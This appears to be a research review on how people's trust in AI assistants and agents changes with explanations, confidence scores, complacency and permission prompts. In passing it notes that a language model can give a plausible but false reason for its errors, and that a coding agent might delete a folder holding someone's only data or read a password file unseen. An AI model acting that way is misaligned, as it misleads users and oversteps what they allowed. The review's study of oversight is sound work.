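A message can also help by explaining what caused the errors. Suppose another assistant makes ten errors in 100 invoices, all of them among the 20 handwritten ones. A user who doesn't know this has to check all 100 to catch every error, which takes five hours. If the assistant correctly explains that it misreads handwriting, the user can check only those 20 and catch all ten errors in one hour. Their trust should fall for handwritten invoices and rise for printed ones. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation improves the specificity of trust, whether or not it changes the overall level.

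A wrong explanation could do more damage than no explanation. If the assistant blamed foreign currencies and the user checked only 20 printed invoices in euros, they would miss all ten errors. A language model can give a plausible but false reason for a mistake, so the user should test the explanation before changing what they check. They could check a few invoices of each kind to see where the errors occur.

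## How explanations and confidence displays affect trust over repeated use

Users get much of their information about how an assistant works, or how sure it is, before a task or alongside ordinary answers, not only after a mistake. This information may be advance notice of the system's limits, reasons for a particular answer, or stated confidence, such as "80% sure" or a range of likely values. It might steady trust by making errors less surprising, raise trust whether or not the answers are right, or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Only the last effect makes people better at catching errors, and researchers can't tell from a trust questionnaire which effect occurred.

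### Warning drivers before a malfunction

In 2019, researchers at Ulm University reported two driving simulator experiments. A self-driving car overtook other vehicles on a motorway while the driver played a game on a tablet. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre. For some drivers, the car malfunctioned shortly before the fourth rating, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

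The second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of advance notice. About half of the drivers learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The other drivers learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

Among drivers without the notice, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 after the malfunction, then rose to 5.55 one manoeuvre later. Among those with the notice, it fell from 5.75 to 5.67, then rose to 5.83. The notice did not significantly lower initial trust (5.19 with it and 5.33 without).

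These groups had only 11 and 12 people. The researchers analysed each group separately and found a significant dip in one but not the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the dips differed. The experiment also can't separate the effect of hearing a reason for the stop from the effect of practising it. In the first experiment, all 31 drivers had practised an emergency stop without hearing a reason for it. Trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 among those who later had a malfunction, so practice alone apparently didn't prevent the dip.

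The notice probably changed what drivers counted as a failure. A car that stops beside a white truck, after a warning that it might, is working as described. Lower initial trust, which makes a failure less surprising in the Beta model, can't explain the result, because the notice hardly changed drivers' initial trust. It is reasonable to excuse an error because of a warning when the warning is specific. A general disclaimer that an assistant can make mistakes covers every possible error, so a user who treated it the same way would never count any error against the assistant.

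By the end of the drive, the two groups that had a malfunction trusted the car about equally (5.96 without the notice and 5.90 with it). The notice therefore prevented a drop in trust that would have lasted for one rating. It would have been more useful if the notice had made drivers watch the road more closely near white trucks, but the researchers measured only trust and beliefs about the car.

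### Explanations over seven days of use

Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, followed 171 people who used a study assistant called PLANT for seven days. Each day, PLANT picked out the most relevant parts of a text about technology, and participants then took a five-question quiz, with a half-euro bonus for each right answer. The researchers had chosen the passages by hand, but participants thought algorithms were choosing them.

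On the fourth day, about half of the participants received faulty recommendations. Throughout the week, about half of all participants could open a general description of how PLANT worked. Those in this half who received faulty advice then got a notice that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was solved. They could click to see which passages PLANT should have recommended. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

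| Group | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct, with explanations | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Always correct, no explanations | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Faulty on day 4, with explanations | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Faulty on day 4, no explanations | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

The general description had no measurable effect. Trust on the first day was about the same with and without it. While PLANT's advice was correct, explanations affected neither the level of trust nor how it changed over the week. They didn't reduce the drop in trust after the fault either, since trust fell by about ten points with explanations and nine without. Only the notice given to the Ulm drivers seemed to reduce the drop, possibly because it described the situation in which the car would fail, whereas PLANT's description was about how it produced its recommendations.

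Explanations may have sped up the recovery. Between the fourth and fifth days, trust rose by 11.4 points in the group with explanations and by 3.9 in the group without. This difference was significant, and Zafari and colleagues had predicted a larger rise with explanations. They still treat the result as null, because the two groups' trust on day five did not differ significantly. The group with explanations had fallen slightly further, so it had a little more to regain, but it returned to its day-three level while the other group was still five points short.

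The notice that helped was an explanation given after an error, and its assurance turned out to be true because PLANT's last three recommendations were correct. If the fault had continued, the same notice might have restored trust in a faulty assistant.

In interviews and a focus group after the study, several participants said they wanted explanations to be available even if they would not open them. Zafari and colleagues suggest that just having explanations available may make a system seem more trustworthy. If so, explanations can raise trust even among people who never open them and so can't use them to find errors.

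The researchers first tried a seven-week version of the study, but only 13 of 75 participants finished it. They then cut the study to seven days and began paying people for their quiz results, and 171 of 205 finished.

### Reasons and the acceptance of wrong answers

Good explanations should make people more willing to follow a right answer and less willing to follow a wrong one. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*. Participants estimated prison sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system. The system was either accurate or inaccurate, and it gave either human-like or more abstract explanations.

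People trusted the accurate system more and relied on it more. Their trust in it also rose over the 20 cases, and their reliance on it did not decline. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the system was accurate. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports the same pattern for trust, and a replication gave similar results.

An inaccurate system's style of explanation apparently couldn't make up for its poor advice, which is encouraging. However, each participant used only one system, so the study compared people who had a good adviser with people who had a bad one. It doesn't show that human-like explanations helped anyone spot the accurate system's occasional errors. If those explanations made people more likely to follow all of the accurate system's advice, they also made people more likely to follow its worst advice.

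Kahr and colleagues also found that trust and reliance in earlier cases predicted both trust and reliance in later ones. This could mean that good experiences build on one another, or that some people are more trusting than others throughout.

Other experiments have counted reliance on right and wrong advice separately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study that compared two kinds of explanation with none. Participants without explanations followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations. The rate was 62.5% with feature-based explanations, which show how parts of the input influenced a recommendation, and 70.9% with predicted outcomes, which show the system's forecast of what will follow from a decision. Even without explanations, people followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some ability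 to tell the two apart. Neither kind of explanation seems to have reduced their reliance on wrong advice. The study took about ten minutes and individual results varied widely, so the exact size of the increase with predicted outcomes is uncertain.

A language model's reasons can have a larger effect. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students gave up confident, correct answers far more often after a conversation with the model than after a one-line hint. A conversation is also longer than a hint and lets the model answer objections, so the gap may not be due to the reasons alone.

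Explanations can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes on a 25-by-25 grid, with explanations highlighted on the maze. The experiments varied the effort and benefits involved in the task and were designed to keep differences in trust from affecting the results. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes a wrong answer easier to detect. Checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall takes less effort than solving the maze, but verifying a fluent paragraph about a legal question may take as much effort as answering the question.

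Vasconcelos gave participants a training phase with the AI, because people in early tests had behaved erratically until they knew the system. The results therefore describe users already familiar with an AI and its explanations, and may not apply to a person's first few encounters.

These experiments are hard to compare because their methods differ. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Trust is the Same* that studies differ in whether people see the AI's suggestion immediately or must answer first, and in whether researchers measure what people report or what they do. An explanation might have little effect on someone who has already worked out an answer but a large effect on someone who has nothing to compare it with.

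### Showing gig drivers a range of earnings

A tool can state its confidence in forms other than a percentage. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 American rideshare and food-delivery drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. The drivers used it during their normal paid work on seven days within a 14-day period.

All participants saw hourly estimates, but the researchers varied how the tool presented its figures. One group saw an average for the whole week, and another saw one for each day. A third group saw ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings. The last group saw the same ranges with hedged wording, which described what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average" instead of what "you will earn".

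| Display | Trust before use (1–5) | Trust during use (1–5) | Continued reliance (0–1) | Trust at the end (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.59 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 | 3.27 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 | 3.52 |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 | 3.21 |

All columns except the first are adjusted estimates from statistical models, so the figures are best compared down each column and not across.

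Ranges raised drivers' trust before they had used the tool, although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower it by drawing attention to possible errors. During use, ranges no longer had a significant advantage over the weekly average, and by the end trust did not differ significantly between any of the displays. Drivers' experience with the tool had a more consistent effect. They trusted it more on days when they felt they had earned at least what it estimated, and on those days they were also more likely to keep relying on it, even at the same level of trust.

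Drivers who saw daily averages or hedged ranges kept relying on the tool significantly more than those who saw the weekly average, although they trusted it slightly less. Chen and colleagues suggest that realistic expectations kept drivers interested. But the study counted drivers as relying on the tool only if they completed the next day's survey and had not asked to use the tool less. The measure therefore partly reflects who stayed in the study, and 18 of the 51 drivers left before the seventh day. Each display also had only about a dozen drivers, and there were several comparisons, so differences that only just reach significance could easily be due to chance.

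The interviews suggest that people don't always read a range as a statement of uncertainty. Three drivers who liked the ranges said they focused somewhat on the optimistic figure. One of them lost trust in the tool largely because its pessimistic figures seemed too low. This driver found it hard to imagine another driver earning so little, even though the figures came from what drivers had actually earned.

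### Learning what confidence scores mean

An AI system may report 90% confidence but be right only 70% of the time. People who use it often could learn to discount its claims, as they might with an overconfident colleague. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether they do. In each of 50 trials, 200 people watched moving dots for one second and saw an AI's judgment of which colour had more dots, with a confidence score. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help them decide.

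The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. The table shows the middle confidence score for right and wrong answers, calculated from the researchers' settings, and how often people judged the AI correctly.

| Confidence pattern | Middle score when right | Middle score when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
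|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the standard group, the best strategy was to believe any answer given with more than 50% confidence. The best threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. The reversed AI was usually right when its confidence was low, so the best strategy was to believe it only when its confidence was below 50%.

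People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard pattern. The group with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten, while its acceptance of right answers rose to 92%. A single trust rating would not show this improvement, because people became more willing to believe some answers and less willing to believe others.

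The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% failed to learn it, based on a cutoff of 60% correct over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed ended up ignoring the confidence scores, because they had stopped believing that high confidence meant a right answer without learning that it meant a wrong one.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that splits trust into two parts:

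log-odds that the answer is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, so they are zero at 50% and rise with the probability. Baseline trust is how much a person believes the AI regardless of its confidence score, and sensitivity is how much the score affects their belief. At the start, baseline trust averaged 0.60 and sensitivity 0.69. A person with these values thinks an answer given with 50% confidence is about 65% likely to be right, and one given with 90% confidence about 89% likely.

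After each trial, a version of the delta rule adjusts the person's baseline trust and sensitivity to the AI's confidence in proportion to how wrong their expectation was. If the AI is 90% confident and wrong, baseline trust drops to 0.19 and sensitivity to 0.59 at the learning rates estimated for the overconfident group. The person would then give the next answer with 90% confidence an 82% chance of being right, and the next with 50% confidence a 55% chance. Over 50 trials in that group, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while sensitivity rose to nearly 3. People had become sceptical of the AI in general but had learned to take its highest confidence scores seriously.

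These results show what people can learn under very favourable conditions. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, so a perfect strategy would have judged 97% of answers correctly. An assistant whose confidence is only loosely related to its accuracy would be harder to judge. Participants got feedback after every trial, which is rare in everyday use. The median participant finished in about nine minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the learning lasts.

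A user's correction for overconfident scores can also become outdated. A user who has learned to reject any answer below 75% confidence will reject too many if an update makes the scores accurate, since an answer given with 70% confidence would then be right 70% of the time. If the user no longer checks rejected answers, they may take a long time to notice.

### When a smaller drop in trust is worse

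An explanation that makes trust fall less after a failure is an improvement only if the failure gives little new information about what the system will do next, though researchers often count any smaller drop as a success. The Ulm drivers already knew that reflections could stop the car, so one such stop gave them little reason to trust it less. If the car had begun stopping several times an hour, the same explanation could have led them to excuse a worsening fault.

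Under the delta rule, a lower learning rate makes a user's trust steadier but slower to adjust when accuracy changes. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and its user notices every error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the user's estimate of its accuracy typically strays about 5 percentage points from the truth by chance. If explanations make each error seem less important and halve the learning rate to 0.05, the typical deviation shrinks to about 3.5 points. If an update then lowers the assistant's accuracy to 80%, the user's estimate closes half the gap in about seven answers at the original rate, but takes about 14 at the lower rate. In a job where each error does serious harm, that delay matters more than the steadier estimate before the update.

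Trust can also become steady without explanations. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions* reports that participants became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with an AI system, a tolerance that "may not always be appropriate". If an experienced user is also given a plausible reason for every error, their trust may stay unchanged for both reasons.

Large changes in trust can indicate learning. In Li and Steyvers' overconfident group, baseline trust fell sharply as people got better at rejecting wrong answers. If a message had persuaded them to keep their initial trust, their ratings might have been steadier, but they might also have accepted more wrong answers. A drop in trust can also last longer than is useful, as it did in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting experiment.

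An assistant can use explanations to raise a person's trust when it is too low and lower it when it is too high. Srinivasan (2025) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Inappropriate reliance here includes both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, so an assistant could lower the total while making one of the two errors more common. The share of wrong answers that people still accept is a better measure of how well they catch mistakes.

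## Why people check less when an assistant is usually right

An assistant that is right 98% of the time gives its user 49 good answers for every bad one. Someone who checks all 50 is mostly confirming correct answers, and few people keep it up. Checking can decline for reasons that don't involve a mistake by the user, so the decline isn't always complacency.

### Four causes and their predictions

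A user may decide that checking is no longer worth the effort, because errors have become rare or checking takes too long. With habituation, the user still opens each answer or approval prompt, but their response weakens with repetition until they approve without reading. Attention can also fade during a long stretch of monitoring, even in someone who wants to catch every error. People can also lose the skill that checking requires, or never acquire it, because the assistant now does the work that would have given them practice.

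| Cause | When checking should get worse | What should improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks no longer pay | When errors become rarer or checks slower | Higher stakes, quicker checks, or news that errors have increased |
| Habituation | As similar prompts pile up, whatever the stakes | Fewer prompts, or one that looks different |
| Fading attention | Over minutes, within one session | A break or a change of task |
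| Loss of skill | Over weeks or months | Practice, but not a break or higher stakes |

Several causes can affect one person at once. A developer approving a coding agent's hundredth command of the day may be tired, may have stopped reading the prompts, and may also be right that the command is almost certainly safe.

Making people respond more often doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the practice of having industrial plant operators log instrument readings to keep them alert, and observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

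### When a check is worth its cost

On average, checking an answer pays when:

error rate × loss from an undetected error × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose an undetected error causes 100 minutes of rework, and a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 100 × 0.8 = 8 minutes of rework, which is more than the 5 minutes it takes. If the error rate falls to 2%, a check saves only 1.6 minutes on average, so the user does better to stop checking. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 6.25%.

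An undetected error might also waste 900 minutes of other people's time, perhaps because colleagues build on a wrong figure. At an error rate of 2%, a check would then save the whole group 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 16 minutes, more than three times as long as the check takes. At any error rate between 0.625% and 6.25%, skipping the check saves the user time but wastes time for the group as a whole.

The table shows the average results for 100 answers.

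| Situation | Errors that get through | User's time on checks and errors | Other people's losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, user checks everything | 2 | 700 minutes | 1,800 minutes | 2,500 minutes |
| Wrong 2% of the time, user checks nothing | 2 | 200 minutes | 1,800 minutes | 2,000 minutes |
| Wrong 2% of the time, user checks everything | 0.4 | 540 minutes | 360 minutes | 900 minutes |

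The better assistant makes a fifth as many errors, but once the user stops checking, just as many go uncaught as before. The only benefit is the 500 minutes the user saves.

Error rates near 2% occur in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for hallucinations (invented content) and 3.45% for omissions in clinical summaries written by language models. These rates are low enough for errors to go unnoticed in individual summaries, but the errors add up when a hospital produces many summaries.

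A catch rate of 80% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the catch rate is 30% and the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a 5-minute check saves the user only 3 minutes on average, so checking would have taken more time than it saved even before the assistant improved. At the 2% error rate, a check would save the group 6 minutes, barely more than the 5 minutes it takes.

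The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but a draft gives no sign that the AI tool left out a precedent. Finding the missing precedent means doing the research again, so a five-minute read of the draft is unlikely to catch the omission. The physicians, however, caught omissions about as often as other errors, possibly because a short reply is easy to compare with what the patient asked.

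The loss from an error may change too, since people may give larger tasks to an assistant they have come to trust. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the loss per error rises from 100 minutes to 500, a check is still worth 8 minutes. A user who stops checking because errors have become rare would then be making a mistake even by their own standards.

Checking also lets the user find out whether the assistant is still as reliable as before, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Suppose a user checks one answer in ten, and an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. Each check now has an 8% chance of finding an error, so the user will need an average of 12.5 checks, spread over 125 answers, to catch the first one. A user who checks nothing will learn of the change only from errors that come to light without checking. Occasional checks can therefore be worth making even when the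 errors they catch don't justify the effort.

### Why it can pay to leave checking to others

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study a related conflict between private and shared interests. They use evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy others who do well. In their model, AI developers choose whether to make a safe or an unsafe product, and users choose whether to adopt it and how often to check it. They define trust as reduced monitoring, a behaviour rather than an attitude.

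In the main simulations, each user deals with a developer for ten rounds. The user gains 4 units from each round with a safe product and loses 0.8 from each round with an unsafe one. With a safe developer, a user who always checks does so ten times. A user who checks until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, and then checks a quarter of the time, checks 4.75 times on average. A user who never checks does best with a safe developer, because each check reduces the user's payoff.

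Safe development earns the developer 3.5 units per round. Unsafe development earns 3.9 from users who never check, but only 0.39 from those who do, because they leave after the first round. With these payoffs, if every user tries the product, unsafe development is more profitable only when more than about 89% of users never check. This means that about 11% of users checking is enough to keep the product safe for everyone, but only they bear the burden of checking. Each of them would be slightly better off if they stopped while the others continued.

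In the simulations, developers settled on safe products when each check reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When each check reduced it by 0.5 units, users checked less once products were safe, developers began cutting corners, users checked more again, and the cycle repeated. When each check reduced it by 1 unit, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe products, and users eventually stopped using them.

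These simulations used a small penalty for unsafe development. If the penalty exceeds the extra cost of making a safe product, developers have a reason to make safe products even when nobody checks. If it doesn't, and an unsafe product still gives users some benefit, the model can settle into a state where nearly everyone uses unsafe AI.

Bashir and colleagues used no data from real users, and their assumptions make checking more effective than it usually is. In their model, a check always reveals whether the product is safe, whereas the physicians missed most of the planted errors. They also treat an unsafe product as a developer's deliberate choice. This assumption fits a decision to skimp on testing better than it fits a single invented citation, which no developer chose to include.

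### Steady reliability and competing tasks

The classic evidence on complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

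When the automation's reliability was constant, people caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with roughly four-fifths when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a separate experiment where monitoring was the only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

People were best at detection when they had nothing to do except watch. Fading attention alone can't easily explain this, because it should have made detection poor in that condition. Competition between tasks seems to have mattered more. Looking at the automated system took attention away from steering and fuel, which gave people a reason to check it less.

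Reasoned judgement could partly explain the difference between constant and varying reliability. If a system's reliability keeps changing, people learn how well it is working now each time they check, whereas after 20 minutes with a steady system they have less to learn. But a good track record can't be the whole explanation, because some people in the constant-reliability condition had consistently poor automation, which they should have watched closely according to the formula.

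People may also monitor less without consciously deciding to. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model, built from networks of simple connected units, that reproduced both the basic fall in monitoring and the effect of varying reliability. This doesn't prove that people work the same way, but it shows that the experimental pattern alone is not evidence of a conscious decision to stop checking.

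Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. They saw complacency as overlapping with automation bias, with attention central to both. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a decision aid instead of looking for other information, which can lead people to miss a problem the aid hasn't flagged or to act on wrong advice.

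Someone who answers email while an agent edits files divides their attention, as the people in the flight simulator did. But reviewing an agent's work can take much longer than glancing at a gauge, so switching tasks may require more effort. The user can also usually read the changes afterwards, which the people in the simulator could not do. So the detection rates from 1993 are a poor guide to how many errors an agent's user would miss.

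### Long watches and rare errors

Bainbridge argued that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults. She cited vigilance research going back to 1950 and wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor an automatic system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

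This can still be true even though people in the 1993 experiment detected faults very well when they had only one task. Those sessions lasted 30 minutes, about the length of Bainbridge's limit, and a simulator that produces enough faults to measure detection has more happening than most control rooms. The experiment shows that monitoring alone doesn't quickly cause people to miss faults, but not that they could watch all day for something that happens once a month.

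People can also miss rare targets when they have unlimited time to look. In visual search experiments, participants look for a particular object in an image, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first of these experiments to vary how often the target appeared. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

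Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains why missing one of these rare tumours differs from an ordinary vigilance failure. In vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist decides to move on. A missed tumour may therefore mean the radiologist stopped searching too soon, or saw something suspicious and decided it was harmless.

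When people dismiss a suspicious mark as harmless, they may be requiring stronger evidence before they report a target, which psychologists call a shift in criterion. This can be sensible, because an ambiguous shape in a bag is much more likely to be harmless if only one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon than if half of them do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier studies to examine how feedback affects these shifts. When targets are rare, feedback mostly tells people that they were right to report nothing, which may encourage them to keep doing so.

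*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect occurs even in trained professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers, and that drivers become less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Researchers have found the effect hard to reduce.

If people also miss a larger share of AI errors when errors are rarer, the catch rate used to calculate the value of a check falls as the assistant improves. Checks then lose value slightly faster than the error rate alone suggests. People would still miss far fewer errors in total, provided they keep checking. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues reported, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images containing 500, and three in 1,000 images containing ten.

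It is uncertain how far this applies to written answers. An airport screener knows roughly what a gun looks like on an X-ray, but a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. A user can also check the sentence against another source instead of relying on noticing something odd.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also thought that automation would gradually make operators worse at judging it. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. She reported concern that automated plants relied on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need human help, might therefore need the most investment in training.

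Supervisors also need to know what is currently happening. Plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who is interrupted by an agent's approval prompt halfway through a long task has had no such preparation, however skilled they are.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code an agent has written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. About half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

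Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which is a large difference. When they had to add features without the agent, they did not do significantly better than the chatbot group, even though they had started with better code. Beginners who used the agent produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less, so the quality of the code hid the difference in skill.

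Understanding also varied with how students reviewed the agent's work. Those who sometimes accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for those who sometimes let changes through by sending the next prompt. The more careful reviewers had scored higher on a quiz before the task, but the pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for those scores. These groups had only seven and six people, so the numbers are rough. Even the careful reviewers averaged less than the chatbot group.

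Some students had stopped reviewing the agent's code. Two said they felt no need to inspect the changes because they could preview the website, a quick check that would reveal many faults. Another rarely reviewed the code despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Students recognised that they understood their code less well when they used the agent, but they still preferred using it.

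The experiment took place in one session, so it shows that students did not come to understand particular code, not that their general ability declined. Some of the questions tested whether students remembered what was in their files, which is easier for people who typed the code themselves. The agent group did clearly worse on every type of question except the one that asked what would happen if a piece of code changed. That type is arguably the closest to what a reviewer has to work out when an agent proposes an edit.

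Even so, poor understanding makes later checks slower and less effective. In the earlier example, checking an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time took 5 minutes and saved 8. If unfamiliar code raises the time to 9 minutes, the check takes longer than the 8 minutes it saves. The user then reads less of the code, and the next check takes even longer. Skipping one check can be reasonable and still lead to a loss of the ability to check, which would not return immediately if the stakes later rose.

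### Whether complacency is a fair description

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about aviation safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's (2000) objection that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with several things to watch has to choose where to look, and even someone who chooses perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs.

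A missed error does not by itself show that a user was complacent. Suppose a user checks one answer in five, at random, and each check catches 80% of errors. They will miss 84% of all errors. Whether that is careless depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how much harm the errors cause, and how much time and effort a check takes. The missed error alone doesn't show any of these. An investigator who already knows about the error can also easily say which answer the user should have checked.

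To separate complacency from reasonable sampling, researchers first need to work out how much checking would have been worthwhile, given what the person could have known at the time. They can then test whether people check more when errors matter more. Suppose an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and a label truthfully tells users that an error in certain answers would waste 1,000 minutes of their time instead of 100. People who had stopped checking for good reasons should start checking the labelled answers, where a 5-minute check saves 16 minutes on average, and continue to skip the rest. People who skip both kinds are checking too little, provided they noticed the label.

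People who sensibly check only a sample of answers will mostly miss errors in answers they never opened, while people who have stopped paying attention will also miss obvious errors in answers they opened and apparently read. Records of what people opened or where they looked could distinguish the two. If misses become more common late in a session and less common after a break, fading attention is the likelier cause. People who read carefully after a break and still can't recognise the error probably lack the necessary skill.

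*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. People therefore seem to miss some rare targets because of their priorities, which they can change. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. People may have given the reward too little weight, or it may have been too small to justify searching longer for something so rare.

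A user can check often enough to protect their own time but too little to protect other people's. In the earlier example, an error would lose the user 100 minutes and other people 900. To be more careful, that user would have to spend 5 minutes on each extra check to save themselves 1.6 minutes on average. They would have more reason to check if they shared the other people's losses or if someone paid them for the time.

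## How people supervise AI agents as experience accumulates

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can usually check it before acting on it, but an agent may act before the user has a finished result to check. To fix a failing test, a coding agent might read a dozen files, install a package, delete an old folder, edit the code and run the test again. The repaired code may be correct even if the deleted folder held the only copy of someone's data.

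### Judging actions as well as results

The user of an agent has to judge its actions as well as its output. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the finished code. The agent's request for permission may not reveal much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever code the script contains.

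People can supervise an agent before, during or after its work.

| Way of supervising | When the user decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before the action | Prompts are frequent and may not show what the action will do |
| Interrupting a running agent | During the work | The user has to be watching and may react too late |
| Reviewing finished work | After the agent stops | Any harm has already happened and may not show in the result |

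Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits before an agent started, planned tasks with it, watched it work and reviewed its output. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

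Most people combine several methods of supervising agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. But 40.2% also said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. A user who approves actions less carefully may therefore be supervising less overall, or may have shifted effort to another method.

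### Approving each action

Anthropic published the largest study of approvals in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking for most approvals by default. Under the new default, called auto mode, an automatic check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic was justifying a product change, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. A plan is easier to read than a command, and users see it before the agent starts the task. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer may want a different design, whereas hardly anyone has a preference about how an agent lists the contents of a folder. The gap suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show how many of the approved prompts they read.

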